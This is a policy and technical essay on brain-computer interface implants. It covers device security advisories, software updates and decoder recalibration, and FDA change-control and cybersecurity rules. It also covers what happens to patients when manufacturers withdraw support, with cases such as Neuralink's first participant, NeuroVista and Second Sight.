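The first is about the Flow FL-100, a headset that stimulates the brain through the scalp. NIST's *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, warns that a person within Bluetooth range could change the stimulation. CISA's advisory, reproduced in Blue Goat Cyber's *Flow Neuroscience FL-100*, adds that the person could override the safety limits. CISA knew of no attacks, and the remedy is a firmware update through the company's app. The second is about Pulsetto's vagus nerve stimulator. According to Lutra Security's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026), the flaw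 affects every version, and Pulsetto had not responded to CISA's requests to work on a remedy.

Someone who hears about either flaw can take the device off, but a person with an implant can't, so they depend on the manufacturer to respond when a researcher reports a problem.

Intruders have got into the manufacturers' own systems. In April 2026 someone gained access to data in Medtronic's corporate systems. Medtronic (2026) found no effect on its products or on patient safety, and said that it keeps its corporate, product and manufacturing networks separate. This evidence comes from the company's own investigation, but such separation is what one would want after 2018. An attack can evidently also disrupt patients' care without reaching any device. In March 2026 Stryker, another device maker, suffered what Claims Journal (2026) calls a destructive cyberattack. Stryker's *Customer Updates*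 reported that its devices remained safe, but shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants.

### What carries over to a decoder

A decoder often runs on a computer outside the body, as in Neuralink's trial and in T15's home. This makes repair easier than it was for Abbott, because a failed software update should not require surgery. But a general-purpose computer has more software to attack than an implant does, and more people have access to it. An intruder who broke into the computer could change what the decoder does without going near the implant.

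Abbott's patients needed only one update, but a decoder may also need refitting every day. If updates were left incomplete at Abbott's rate of 0.161%, a person who had one update a day would have a 44% chance of at least one incomplete update within a year. At Abbott's 0.003% rate of complete failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 1.1%. These figures are only an illustration, because installing new weights on an external computer should be much safer than installing new firmware in a pacemaker. But a malfunction rate that is acceptable for a single update can be unacceptable for daily updates, and recovery from failed updates has to work routinely.

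Recovery is also harder for a brain implant. A pacemaker can go back to its old firmware, but an old decoder may no longer work because the user's brain signals drift. A useful backup would need a recent copy of the decoder and a quick way to recalibrate it. The implant should also wait to restore the backup until an interruption would do little harm. Abbott's device programmer won't start an update if the patient's heart is racing, because a defibrillator can't give a shock while the new firmware loads. A speech decoder could follow a similar rule and never restart in the middle of a conversation.

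The FDA advised pacemaker clinics to print or save a patient's settings before the update and make sure afterwards that nothing had changed. This check would not work for a decoder, because it has too many weights for anyone to read and a refit is supposed to change them. Developers could instead keep a fixed set of recordings with known wording, run the old and new versions of the decoder on it, and show the user any sentence that came out differently. T15's system already does part of this by testing each new version on held-out sentences. An average score is not enough, because a decoder can improve on common sentences while getting worse on the unusual ones that a particular user cares about.

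Schroder and colleagues recommend that every implant have a non-surgical update route, but such a route need not be remote. Abbott's update required no surgery, but it did require a wand held over the patient's chest. Pycroft and colleagues suggested that it may be better to keep firmware updates off the internet and require an authorisation available only in a clinic. That closes a route to attackers, but a trip to a clinic is much harder for a person with ALS than for most people with a pacemaker, and the uptake of Abbott's update suggests that many devices would go unrepaired for years. It would be reasonable to send changes to the external software remotely, after checking that they are genuine, and to have a technician visit the user's home to update the implant's firmware.

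The advice to let patients switch off the wireless connection needs a similar qualification. Schroder and colleagues assume that a BCI needs a connection only at regular intervals, to transfer data or change settings. Neuralink's implant sends data to the decoder constantly, so turning off that link turns off the BCI. The user can safely turn off the computer's internet connection instead, provided the developer has designed the system to run without it. This is possible in principle for T15, whose language models run in his home, but a decoder that relied on a company's server would stop working. Pycroft and colleagues mention that Dick Cheney reportedly had the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator disabled while he was US vice president, which he could do because the defibrillator would keep working without it.

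Strict authentication can hinder emergency care. A doctor may need to adjust the stimulator of an unconscious patient who can't supply a password, so Pycroft and colleagues conclude that an implant must have an emergency mode, even though an attacker might exploit it. The danger would be smaller if that mode could only return the stimulator to a fixed setting chosen in advance by the patient's clinician, leaving the thresholds and limits locked. Turning stimulation off would be a worse default, since for some patients stopping it is itself an emergency.

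The user of a speech implant may need it to call for help. If her login expires at night, she can't call her carer. Changing the decoder should therefore require a login, but everyday use should not. The separate logins for viewing and changing would roughly allow this. She also needs a way to block a login without using the decoder, such as T15's eye-operated buttons, in case the decoder is the problem.

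Encryption uses power, which shortens the life of an implant's battery, and replacing the battery may require surgery. Schroder and colleagues cite a survey in which none of seven earlier designs for brain implants supported encryption. The survey dates from 2020 and lists a Neuralink design with 3,072 channels, whereas the company's later implant has 1,024 electrodes, so the survey is weak evidence about current products. The engineers who conducted it also built a 96-channel design that included encryption and stayed within a 15-milliwatt safety limit, so the need to save power is more a reason to use efficient encryption than to leave it out.

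An implant that sends less data has less to encrypt. The early Neuralink design in the survey sampled each electrode 18,600 times a second, while the later implant sends 40 spike counts a second from each, which is over 400 times fewer numbers to encrypt. Schroder and colleagues suggest reducing the work further by requiring encryption only for data that leaves the implant, as long as the implant has no physical port through which someone could read its memory.

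These protections confirm that an update is genuine and that the person making a change has permission, but they don't test whether the change is good for the user. A manufacturer's update that gave the language model more weight, or a copilot a larger share of control, would pass every check at download, transfer and installation. Whether the user could respond would depend on who held the logins. After Abbott's correction, the pacemaker accepted commands from the company's programmer and home transmitter, and the patient had no login. Schroder and colleagues would let the patient decide who may view the settings and who may change them.

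## Software changes after surgery and the US rules that govern them

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, would probably have lost the use of his implant in 2024 if the company had not been able to change its software. Arbaugh, who was paralysed below the middle of his neck in a swimming accident in 2016, received the implant in January 2024. About a month later it nearly stopped working because most of the 64 threads that carry the electrodes had pulled out of position. Arbaugh took the problem for a software bug, according to Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*. He recalls Neuralink telling him that 85% of the threads had moved, and Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* puts the loss at around 870 of 1,024 electrodes.

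### How Neuralink restored the cursor

Neuralink's implant had been detecting the spikes of individual neurons, which requires an electrode very close to each one. The company switched it to spike band power, a measure of the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode, which gives less detail but works from further away. In an August 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Bliss Chapman of Neuralink describes the change as an over-the-air update to the implant's firmware. The company also refitted the decoder to the new inputs and redesigned the interface.

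Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, a score that combines speed and accuracy on a task in which the user selects squares on a grid. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) and the podcast give these figures:

| Stage | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| First research session | 4.6 |
| Arbaugh's best before the threads moved, by his account | 7.5 |
| Lowest daily best on Neuralink's chart | About 2 |
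| First day after the firmware update | 3 to 4 |
| Best by 8 May 2024 | 8.0 |
| Best by August 2024 | 8.5 |
| Neuralink engineers using a mouse | About 10 |

Arbaugh's score recovered impressively, but it doesn't reflect that he could do less with each selection. Before the threads moved, he could make left and right clicks by attempting to move a finger. Afterwards he had to hold the cursor still for 0.3 seconds to select anything. On the grid he prefers, with 1,225 squares, a correct selection conveys about 10.3 bits, or 11.3 if he must also choose between two kinds of click. By that rough calculation, he went from about 40 correct clicks a minute to about 50 correct hovers.

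He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had lost chess games to accidental selections, and that he kept the cursor moving in circles to prevent them. He once caught himself making the same movement with his hand while trying to fall asleep, when the implant was not in use. He could shorten the time the cursor had to hover before it made a selection, but getting good results at 0.1 seconds required changes to other settings, not all of which he controlled.

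Neuralink's staff chose the remedy. Arbaugh first wanted another operation, and asked whether the company could remove, fix or replace the implant. Popular Science reports that the medical team preferred to avoid more brain surgery and gather information first. That was a sensible choice, and he was delighted with the result. Chapman's description of the update doesn't mention asking for Arbaugh's agreement, though he would almost certainly have agreed.

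It is less clear how promptly Neuralink told him about the fault. Scientific American says the team "soon" informed him. In the podcast, he says he learned of it just before a tour of the company's California site, and he seems to describe several weeks of poor performance before that. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, partly explains this by saying that the team was trying different algorithms and interfaces at the time, so it expected his scores to vary. When software changes often, both the user and the engineers may have trouble telling a failing implant from a bad update. The company told the public about the fault on 8 May, in one paragraph of a post about user experience.

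Arbaugh's case is the strongest argument for letting a manufacturer update an implant after surgery. If Neuralink had been unable to update his, he would have had to choose between a second operation and a nearly useless device. But the software worked around the fault without removing its cause. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes changes to the surgery itself for the second participant, including steps to reduce brain motion and the gap between the implant and the brain.

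Software updates can do much more than fix problems. Seo compares them to Tesla's, which can deliver a "completely new user interface" overnight. The US legal requirements for making such changes depend on whether a company's device is still experimental.

### Changing a device during a trial

An implant like Arbaugh's is legal to use only under an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to test an unapproved device in people. Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the gap*, describe the process, and the FDA's regulations supply the rules for changes:

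1. The company sends the FDA its device design, safety evidence and study plan. An institutional review board, an independent ethics committee, reviews the study and the consent form.
2. To change the device or the plan significantly, the company applies to the FDA again, which normally answers within 30 days. The ethics board must also approve changes that affect participants' rights, safety or welfare.
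3. The company can make a smaller change to the device first and report it within five working days. The change must respond to something learned in the study and must not significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation.
4. The ethics board reviews the whole study at least once a year.

Neuralink didn't say in its post which route it used for Arbaugh's update. It is debatable whether measuring a different feature of brain activity alters a device's basic principles of operation.

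A study plan can include recalibration from the start, so the important decision about a self-updating decoder comes when the FDA and the ethics board approve the plan, long before any particular update. For example, T15's speech decoder refits itself during the day, in a study that Card and colleagues conducted under an investigational exemption. Other changes can require FDA approval even when they have little to do with the decoder. In October 2026, Paradromics needed approval to drop a requirement that participants live within a four-hour drive of a trial site.

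Ethics boards may not be well equipped to examine that plan. Wilkins and colleagues point out that boards see few brain implant trials and struggle to find neurologists, neurosurgeons or cybersecurity experts who know the devices. They are therefore also unlikely to have someone who will question a loss function.

The FDA's consent rules give participants some protection. They can leave a trial at any time without penalty, and where appropriate, the consent form must include a statement that they will be told about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The failure of most of an implant's threads would surely count as such a finding. But leaving the trial is a drastic step for someone who objects only to the latest version of the cursor.

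### Changing a device on the market

Once a trial has shown that a device is safe and effective, the company can apply to sell it. Wilkins and colleagues expect that brain implants will always fall into class III, the FDA's highest risk category, which requires premarket approval. After approval, the company must file a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, and the standard review period for a significant change is 180 days. It can report minor changes afterwards. Moderate-risk devices follow a lighter process, in which a company needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

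This system suits a pacemaker better than a decoder that its maker wants to improve every few weeks. In December 2022 Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan, but anything outside the plan goes back to the FDA.

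The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. A plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. A plan can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between patients, both of which matter for decoders.

### An invented update that passes

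Suppose a company sells a speech implant and has an approved plan with these terms:

| Part of the plan | What it provides |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted change | Retraining the decoder and resetting λ, the weight on the language model prior, between 0.2 and 1 |
| Test data | 2,000 prompted sentences of ten words each, 100 from each of 20 users, all kept out of training |
| Acceptance threshold | A word error rate of at most 5%, and lower than the current version's; no single user above 10% |
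| Notice to users | A message in the app: "Improved accuracy" |

The company raises λ from 0.3 to 0.8 and runs the test. Ninety percent of the test sentences are everyday ones, such as requests for water. The rest contain unusual names, jokes or dialect.

| Type of sentence | Share of test | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday | 90% | 4% | 2% |
| Unusual | 10% | 10% | 20% |
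| All | 100% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The new version passes. The limit for individual users doesn't catch the problem because each user's 100 sentences have the same mix and nobody comes near 10%. The company installs the update, and its message is true.

A user who writes comic verse, and half of whose sentences are unusual, would see her error rate rise from 7% to 11%. If s is the share of a person's sentences that are unusual, the error rate is 4 + 6s percent with the old version and 2 + 18s percent with the new one. The two rates are equal when s is one sixth, so the update makes the decoder less accurate for anyone who has more than one unusual sentence in six.

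The company could fix this part of the problem by testing each update on sentences that users had confirmed as their own, as T15's system does. But the test would still measure only whether the decoder produced the right words. The comic poet might accept more errors overall if the remaining ones were obvious garbles that a listener would query, rather than fluent sentences she never intended. Someone who mostly asks for things and wants to be quick might prefer fewer errors, even if the remaining ones were fluent. A threshold for word error rate can't distinguish between these preferences, and test participants copying the company's sentences have no chance to express them.

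The FDA might refuse to allow so wide a range for λ, but its task is to judge whether the device remains safe and effective for its intended use. If that use is "turning attempted speech into text", it does not include sounding like oneself. A manufacturer could voluntarily write the user's aims into a plan. For example, the plan could let each user try both versions for a week, without knowing which is which, and keep the one she prefers.

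### Section 524B and security updates

The same act of Congress that created change control plans also added section 524B, which deals with cybersecurity. It covers what the law calls cyber devices, meaning devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, a company that applies to sell one has had to do the following:

- Submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device is on sale, including a procedure for handling reports from outside researchers.
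- Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.
- Make updates available on a regular cycle for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical ones.
- Give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

These duties would have addressed much of what went wrong with Medtronic's and Abbott's heart devices. However, they apply to applications for marketing, not for an investigational exemption. The FDA can still examine a trial's security, but the maker of an implant like Arbaugh's does not have the same duties under the statute until it applies to sell the device.

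Section 524B requires the manufacturer to make security updates available, but it does not require the patient to install them or stop the manufacturer from bundling them with other changes. If the invented company combined its new λ with the repair of a serious flaw, the comic poet would have to choose between a decoder that handles her verse badly and one that is open to attack. Delivering security repairs separately would spare her this choice. The company would have to test each repair on more than one version of the decoder, but this would probably cost little compared with developing the implant.

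### Refusing or undoing an update

Neither section 515C nor section 524B gives users a right to refuse an update or return to an earlier version. Section 515C lets the FDA require that a plan include labelling, performance standards and a notification if the device does not function as intended. That notification would not cover the invented case, in which the device works as intended but the user is unhappy with what it is intended to do.

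The FDA's guidance doesn't fill this gap and cannot. These documents carry a standard statement that they do not establish rights for any person and do not bind the agency or the public. A legal right to refuse or reverse an update would need to come from a statute, a regulation, or a contract with the manufacturer.

In practice, whether patients can refuse an update depends on how it is delivered. Abbott's patients could refuse because the update required a visit to a clinic. Remote updates require no visit, so patients lose that chance to refuse unless the developer builds in a prompt. Lex Fridman, describing the app that Arbaugh uses, said that you "just click and get an update", which suggests that Arbaugh could at least choose when to install some updates. Such a button would be more useful if it came with a plain description of the change and a second button to restore the previous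 version.

A right to return to earlier software also has practical limits. Restoring the original firmware on Arbaugh's implant would have put him back at about 2 bits per second. The old version becomes harder to use as people adapt to the new one. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe experiments in which users changed their neural strategies in response to the decoder's behaviour, so somebody who goes back after three months may need to recalibrate and relearn old habits. The right is most useful in the first days after an update, when the user can compare the two versions and has not yet adapted.

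### Where the regulated system ends

Under the August 2026 letter, Paradromics participants may connect their own devices only after the company completes a deployment and testing process agreed with the FDA, Shryock reports. Although the implant is still investigational, the reasoning resembles that of a change control plan, since the FDA reviews the method for checking devices and leaves the individual checks to the company.

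Paradromics divides its software into a decoder and a system called Convey, which turns the decoder's output into text or commands on the connected device. Participants previously used a computing environment that the company supplied. Now Convey can send the words to a phone whose keyboard, operating system and apps come from companies with no role in the trial.

Even if the decoder correctly produces "no visitors today", the phone's autocorrect could change it, or a messaging app could offer a friendlier version. The FDA would not ordinarily review an update to either feature, and Paradromics might not know about it in advance. To the user, either feature is another language model acting on her words, outside the system that the FDA examined. An operating system update could also break the connection to Convey, leaving her unable to write until somebody fixed it.

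Still, the change probably gives users more control. A user can turn off autocorrect on her own phone, while T15 apparently can't turn off his decoder's language model. She can also choose her apps and keep her messages off a computer owned by the company running the trial. If Convey kept a copy of the text as it left the decoder, she could see whether the implant or the phone had changed a sentence and complain to the right company.

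### Locked and adaptive decoders

Regulators have traditionally preferred locked software, which stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. A locked decoder's performance declines over time because the brain signals drift. The main alternatives are to recalibrate the decoder at set times or to let it learn continually.

| Design | What the user has to do | Can she tell that it changed? | What going back requires |
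| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked version | Put up with declining performance until the next release | Yes, if the maker announces releases | The old version, which may no longer fit her signals |
| Scheduled recalibration | Stop and follow targets or prompts | Yes, because she takes part | A saved copy of the previous weights |
| Continual learning | Nothing | Often not | Dated copies and a record of what changed |

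Scheduled recalibration gives the user the clearest opportunity to consent, but it takes time. Arbaugh said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he spent 40 to 45 minutes calibrating to get his best decoder, and that Neuralink wanted to reduce this to seven minutes or less. Daily calibration would take about 274 hours a year at 45 minutes a session, and about 43 hours at seven minutes. Arbaugh said he didn't mind, but he was trying to set records. Someone who just wants to answer her email may be glad to let the software learn in the background.

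If a decoder learns continually and each version is tested only against the last, small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose a plan accepts an update if it raises the error rate on a user's unusual sentences by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Weekly updates could all pass and still raise the rate by 5.2 points in a year. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this.

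Software can also be partly locked and partly adaptive, because a developer can lock the objective and let the weights adapt. The decoder would keep up with drifting signals, while any change to the loss function, λ or the assistance policy would count as a new version that needs the user's agreement. I think this is the most promising arrangement for most decoders. It is harder with networks that learn language patterns and brain signals together, since they have no separate λ to lock. For those, the developer would have to keep the training data fixed and monitor how the network decodes a standard set of unusual sentences.

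### The Yale proposals and the cost of delay

The Yale group that assessed the security of brain implants has also proposed changes to their regulation. Sirbu, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, make nine recommendations to developers and nine to policymakers. Some overlap with the group's security advice on non-surgical updates and restricted access. Others go further:

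- Implants should remain updatable throughout a working life of at least 12 to 15 years.
- Wireless functions should work with common devices, so that users don't depend on one company's special equipment.

- Manufacturers, clinicians and patients should each get their own labels explaining how the decoder works, written for their level of expertise.
- Congress should add an explicit provision on "neurosecurity" to section 524B, to cover attacks that threaten a person's identity as well as their body.

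The labels are the most useful of these proposals for a user who wants to understand an update. The proposed patient label would explain what data the implant sends, who receives it and how patients can monitor their own neural activity. It could easily include what the decoder is trained to achieve and what the latest version changed. The neurosecurity provision is much vaguer. Sirbu and colleagues explain why attacks on the brain are especially serious, but they don't say what a manufacturer would have to do beyond its existing duties.

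They also want patients to be able to give or withhold consent to the use of their data throughout their care, not just at implantation. They don't extend this to software updates, although the argument seems to apply at least as well there, since a new decoder can affect a patient's daily life more than a new use of her recordings does.

One serious objection to stricter rules is that they would delay good updates as well as block bad ones, and delay harms the people the rules are supposed to protect. Decoders are improving quickly. If Arbaugh's update had needed a standard 180-day review, he might have spent half a year at about 2 bits per second when Neuralink already had a much better decoder. Six months may be a large part of the time a person with ALS has left to talk to her family.

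This is a strong argument against reviewing every update in advance, and change control plans are a reasonable response to it. But it does much less to justify denying users a say. Manufacturers could describe each change in plain language, ask users to agree to it and keep the previous version available for a few weeks, all without lengthening the FDA's review. They would have to support two versions at once, and some users would turn down improvements. A time limit on old versions would contain both problems, and an exception for urgent security repairs would prevent the most dangerous refusals.

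## Implants whose makers withdrew support

Keeping an older version of the software helps little once a company stops maintaining the device. Batteries run down, external parts break and software develops faults while the implant is still in someone's head. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026), an article in the North Carolina Law Review, uses a definition of abandonment from a Royal Society summit, which covers any failure to support patients who, through no fault of their own, lack the medical, technical or financial means to keep using an implant safely and effectively.

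### Rita Leggett's seizure warnings

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had suffered erratic seizures for years when she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista. The implant monitored her brain activity and warned her of upcoming seizures. She decided how to respond to each warning, so the device's objective was unusually close to her own. She found the implant a great help.

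Midway through the trial, NeuroVista went bankrupt after investors grew worried about the risk and the continuing cost. No one was left to monitor the implant or replace its batteries. Leggett's husband offered to buy the implant, but NeuroVista refused, partly because it contained proprietary parts. Surgeons then removed it, though she very much wanted to keep it. In a 2020 article in Nature Medicine, she said, "It was like taking away that part of myself that made me complete."

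Saver and Saver do not report what Leggett's consent form promised, but they quote one from another trial, of deep brain stimulation for depression at Emory University. That form made participants or their insurers responsible for the cost of battery replacements and allowed the research team to withdraw a participant if the team felt this was in the person's best interest. Someone who signed a form like that would have little reason to expect to lose a working implant because investors had changed their minds.

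Removal may have been the safest option left by then, since the implant could not have warned her for long without a working battery and someone to monitor it. But she was in that position for financial reasons, and she wanted only to keep the same device, with new batteries and someone to check on it.

### Second Sight's retinal implant

Second Sight's Argus II gave some blind people partial sight by turning images from a camera on their glasses into electrical pulses on the retina. It did not decode users' intentions, but like a decoder, it depended on software and external equipment that users could not replace.

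Second Sight wound down in March 2020, when roughly 350 people worldwide had its implant, according to MIT's *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*, an essay that draws on a 2022 IEEE Spectrum investigation. Users could keep seeing with the implants until something failed, but then they had no source of repairs or software patches. The company never released the source code, which made it harder for anyone else to take over.

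The essay's most striking example is Barbara Campbell, who had partial sight for four years until her implant permanently stopped working on a New York subway platform in 2013. The company wound down seven years later, so the withdrawal of support can't have caused the failure. Her case is better evidence that an implant can fail for good while its maker is still in business.

The Argus users' legal position also differed from Leggett's. Saver and Saver list retinal prostheses among the devices in active clinical use, so people could receive one as ordinary patients. Rules about what researchers owe participants after a trial would not help those patients.

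### Why ending support is a form of control

NeuroVista stopped its software from working but never changed the software's objective. For Leggett, the effect was the same as an update that deleted the warnings. She could see the change but couldn't refuse or reverse it.

A company that has run out of money can't pay to maintain an implant, but it can still control what happens to it by holding the rights that would let somebody else do the work. NeuroVista turned down an offer for the implant, and nobody else could supply one.

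In 2019 Autonomic Technologies halted its trials of a stimulator that treats cluster headaches. More than 700 people had used the device and wanted to continue, but they needed to recalibrate it with software covered by the company's intellectual property rights, and the company refused them permission. They got access only after another firm had acquired the rights and the FDA had granted the device "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the development and review of promising devices.

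Withdrawal would take effect sooner on a movement decoder that needs regular recalibration. T5's decoder became almost useless within two weeks unless somebody refitted it, so a company that stopped providing recalibration would in effect switch the device off after a short delay. T15's speech decoder refits itself on computers in his home and could probably run without its research team until something broke. How much power a company has when it withdraws therefore depends on design decisions it made years earlier.

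Tu counts the loss of functions that participants depend on as a safety outcome, alongside surgical complications and device faults. This is a sensible way to classify what happened to Leggett, because investigators who recorded only infections and broken hardware could have reported the removal of her implant as uneventful.

The BROADEN trial is harder to judge. St. Jude Medical tested electrodes in the brain as a treatment for severe depression, and stopped the trial when a review at six months found no statistically significant advantage over a control group. Forty-four participants who believed they had benefited asked to keep their implants. The company had agreed beforehand to pay either for removal or for rechargeable batteries, but not for maintenance or further surgery, which some of them could not afford. The trial's objective was a difference between group averages, while each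 participant wanted relief from her own depression. Some of the 44 may have improved for other reasons. But a treatment can also help a few people even when its average effect is near zero, and the only way to identify them may be to keep treating them for a while.

### What the law requires

American law would probably not have helped Leggett. *What happens after a neural implant study* notes that the United States has no uniform requirement to provide any services once such a study ends. In *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access*, Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) found that courts have so far refused to recognise any freestanding right to an investigational device. Insurers often refuse to pay for maintaining such a device because it is experimental.

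Saver and Saver review the claims a participant might bring. If the consent form disclosed the risk of losing support, she has usually accepted that risk. She could allege negligence, but courts generally judge doctors by the customs of their profession, and the custom in implant trials has been to offer little support afterwards. As sponsors leave participants without care more often, it becomes harder to show that any one sponsor acted unreasonably.

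Breach of contract claims, which look more promising, can fail because the company itself promised the participants nothing. In two lawsuits against the drug company Amgen, the plaintiffs had Parkinson's disease and had undergone surgery to receive an experimental drug directly into their brains. Amgen stopped its trials after disappointing results. The FDA allowed it to keep supplying certain individuals, but Amgen declined. The plaintiffs pointed to a consent form that let them choose to continue for another 24 months. The courts held that the form was between the participants and the investigators, and that Amgen had a separate agreement with the investigators and their universities. The promise therefore came from the investigators, who had no drug to supply. Saver and Saver expect the same reasoning to apply to implants.

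Regulators have few powers when a maker withdraws support for an implant. An ethics board can withdraw its approval from a study in progress, but that threat has no force once the study is over. No statute or regulation clearly requires the FDA, when it approves an implant, to consider whether patients might later lose access to it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, calls for sponsors and researchers to arrange care in advance for participants who still need an intervention that proved beneficial and reasonably safe. It does not specify how long the care should last, or who decides what counts as a benefit when a participant's own assessment conflicts with the trial data.

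Companies can argue, with some force, that participants knew the terms. In a study that Saver and Saver describe, some participants thought it fair to bear part of the cost themselves if researchers had told them beforehand. But about a third could not remember any discussion of access after the trial, even a few days to a few weeks after consenting. Consent forms also need not list the business reasons for which a sponsor might end a study, and participants who agree to lose an implant that doesn't work have not thereby agreed to lose one that does.

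These American rulings would not have governed Leggett's case. In Australia, Higgins, Blakely and colleagues brought together 24 experts in law, ethics, medicine, engineering and industry, who agreed on 11 recommendations after two workshops and a survey (*Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, 2026). The panel included advocates for disabled people but nobody who had used an implanted neural device, a limitation Higgins and colleagues acknowledge.

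### What people with implants recommend

On 10 November 2026, the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of people who had taken part in implant trials, published recommendations in *OUR BCI* (2026). The document came out of a year of video discussions among the coalition's members. The coalition's founder, Ian Burkhart, developed the project with two Canadian professors, Amanda van Beinum and Jennifer Chandler, under a Canadian research grant. The professors ran the discussions and organised the results, and a core group of participants helped draft and revise the text. The document treats the participants' experience as the main authority for its recommendations.

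Burkhart's history explains much of what the group wants. A diving accident in 2010 paralysed him from the chest down, and he later became the first person to test a brain implant designed for hand control. He went to the laboratory two or three days a week for four hours at a time, and the implant stayed in for seven and a half years. If he kept up that schedule throughout, he spent between 3,000 and 4,700 hours on the research. Surgeons removed the implant in 2021 after an infection developed where a cable entered his scalp, and he lost the arm movement he had regained.

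Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes what the recommendations ask of researchers:

- Maintain devices for a reasonable period after a trial ends.
- Give participants plenty of time to prepare for removal surgery, and set aside extra money to support those who need it.
- Treat brain data as the participant's personal information and let her have it whenever she wants.
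- Make sure that embargoes and nondisclosure agreements don't stop her from sharing it with her own doctors.

Time and money for removal would have made Leggett's loss easier to bear, but neither would have let her keep the implant. The term "reasonable period" is also vague. A sponsor might consider six months reasonable, while a participant might expect support for as long as the device works. Chandler calls the document "version one", and the coalition wants it to lead to a binding code of practice. In the meantime, the coalition asks institutions to turn the recommendations into written plans with timelines and funding commitments.

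Access to data may be important for maintenance. Anyone building a replacement decoder after a company failed would want the user's past recordings and a record of what she was trying to do at each moment. She would do well to get copies during the trial, because after a bankruptcy there may be nobody left to ask. Some participants also have strong privacy reasons for wanting control of their recordings. The Record reports that Galen Buckwalter, one of the project's leads, has electrodes in five areas of his brain, including a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in decisions and inner speech.

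*Brain Pioneers and Moral Entanglement* (2025) makes a philosophical argument for continued access. On its account, participants entrust researchers with their brains, and so with information that would otherwise stay private. This intimacy creates special obligations to them, including one concerning access to a beneficial device after the trial. Saver and Saver accept that researchers owe participants something for the risks they take, but doubt that it must be the device, since help with the standard treatment might be enough. That may be so for someone with epilepsy, but a person who can speak only through her implant may have no comparable alternative.

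### Paying for care and binding successors

A promise of care fails if the company that made it goes bankrupt. Saver and Saver therefore want ethics boards to require the sponsor or research team to post a bond, buy insurance or put funds in a separate account before a trial begins. A board could waive this requirement only by explaining its reasons in writing. The money would be available without a lawsuit, whatever happened to the company.

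The size of the fund depends on what it covers. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* lists continued access, maintenance, removal and medical care among the needs participants may have. As a rough guide, Saver and Saver cite an estimate of $40,000 for replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator. At that rate, a fund for 20 participants would need $800,000, before any yearly maintenance. A well-financed company could probably afford this, but a university laboratory might have to run a smaller trial or none at all. Saver and Saver worry that strict duties would drive investment away from neural implants. They would apply the same rules to any technology that people might lose in this way, since the Amgen plaintiffs depended on a drug as much as Leggett did on a device.

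Funding also does not guarantee care. When NeuroPace, a small company with an epilepsy implant, ran into financial trouble, it sought help paying for participants' care after its study, but academic medical centres and insurers refused. The company donated the device, and doctors agreed to treat uninsured participants without charge, but the hospitals offered only to try to find them free or cheaper care. A dedicated fund would have settled who paid, but it would not have created more doctors who understood the device. Even changing a brain implant's settings often requires specially trained staff.

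Companies also sell their products, and the buyer may not want to support the existing users. Saver and Saver suggest that sponsors plan "legacy programs" to fund continued access after a sale. A sale rescued Autonomic Technologies' users, but they had no way to ensure that it would. A stronger version of the proposal would attach the duty of support to the intellectual property, so that whoever bought the rights would also have to support the users. Creditors would object because the rights would sell for less, but the lower price would reflect the cost of that support, which the users would otherwise have to bear.

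### Holding the code in trust

The MIT essay proposes that any company seeking FDA approval for a neural interface in the highest risk category be required to deposit its source code, model weights and code-signing keys with a federal trust. (A signing key is a secret used to sign software so that a device accepts it as genuine.) The deposit would stay sealed while the company supported the device. If the company went bankrupt, shut down its servers or ended support, the deposit would unlock automatically and the code would enter the public domain, so that volunteers or another company could maintain it.

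This would have come too late for someone in Leggett's position, because NeuroVista failed during a trial. To protect trial participants, the duty to deposit would have to begin with the first implant. The trust would also need someone to decide when support had ended, because a company can let support lapse gradually, for example by still answering emails long after it has stopped fixing faults.

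The essay's best evidence that volunteers can maintain medical software comes from diabetes. Patients built OpenAPS, an open-source system that adjusts insulin delivery automatically, years before a commercial version was available. A randomised trial in 2022 found its algorithm safe and effective. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, another system that began with patients. But insulin systems have many users, who can check the result against a blood glucose reading. A decoder may have only a few dozen users, each with decoder weights fitted to their own brain, and a volunteer can't properly test a change without the person who has the implant.

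Released code would meet some of a user's needs much better than others:

| What the user needs | How far released code would help |
| --- | --- |
| Corrections to faulty software | A good deal, if someone can test and install them |
| Regular recalibration | A good deal, if the release includes the software that trains the decoder |
| Batteries and spare parts | Hardly at all without designs, patent licences and a manufacturer |
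| Clinicians who know the device | A little, as documentation |

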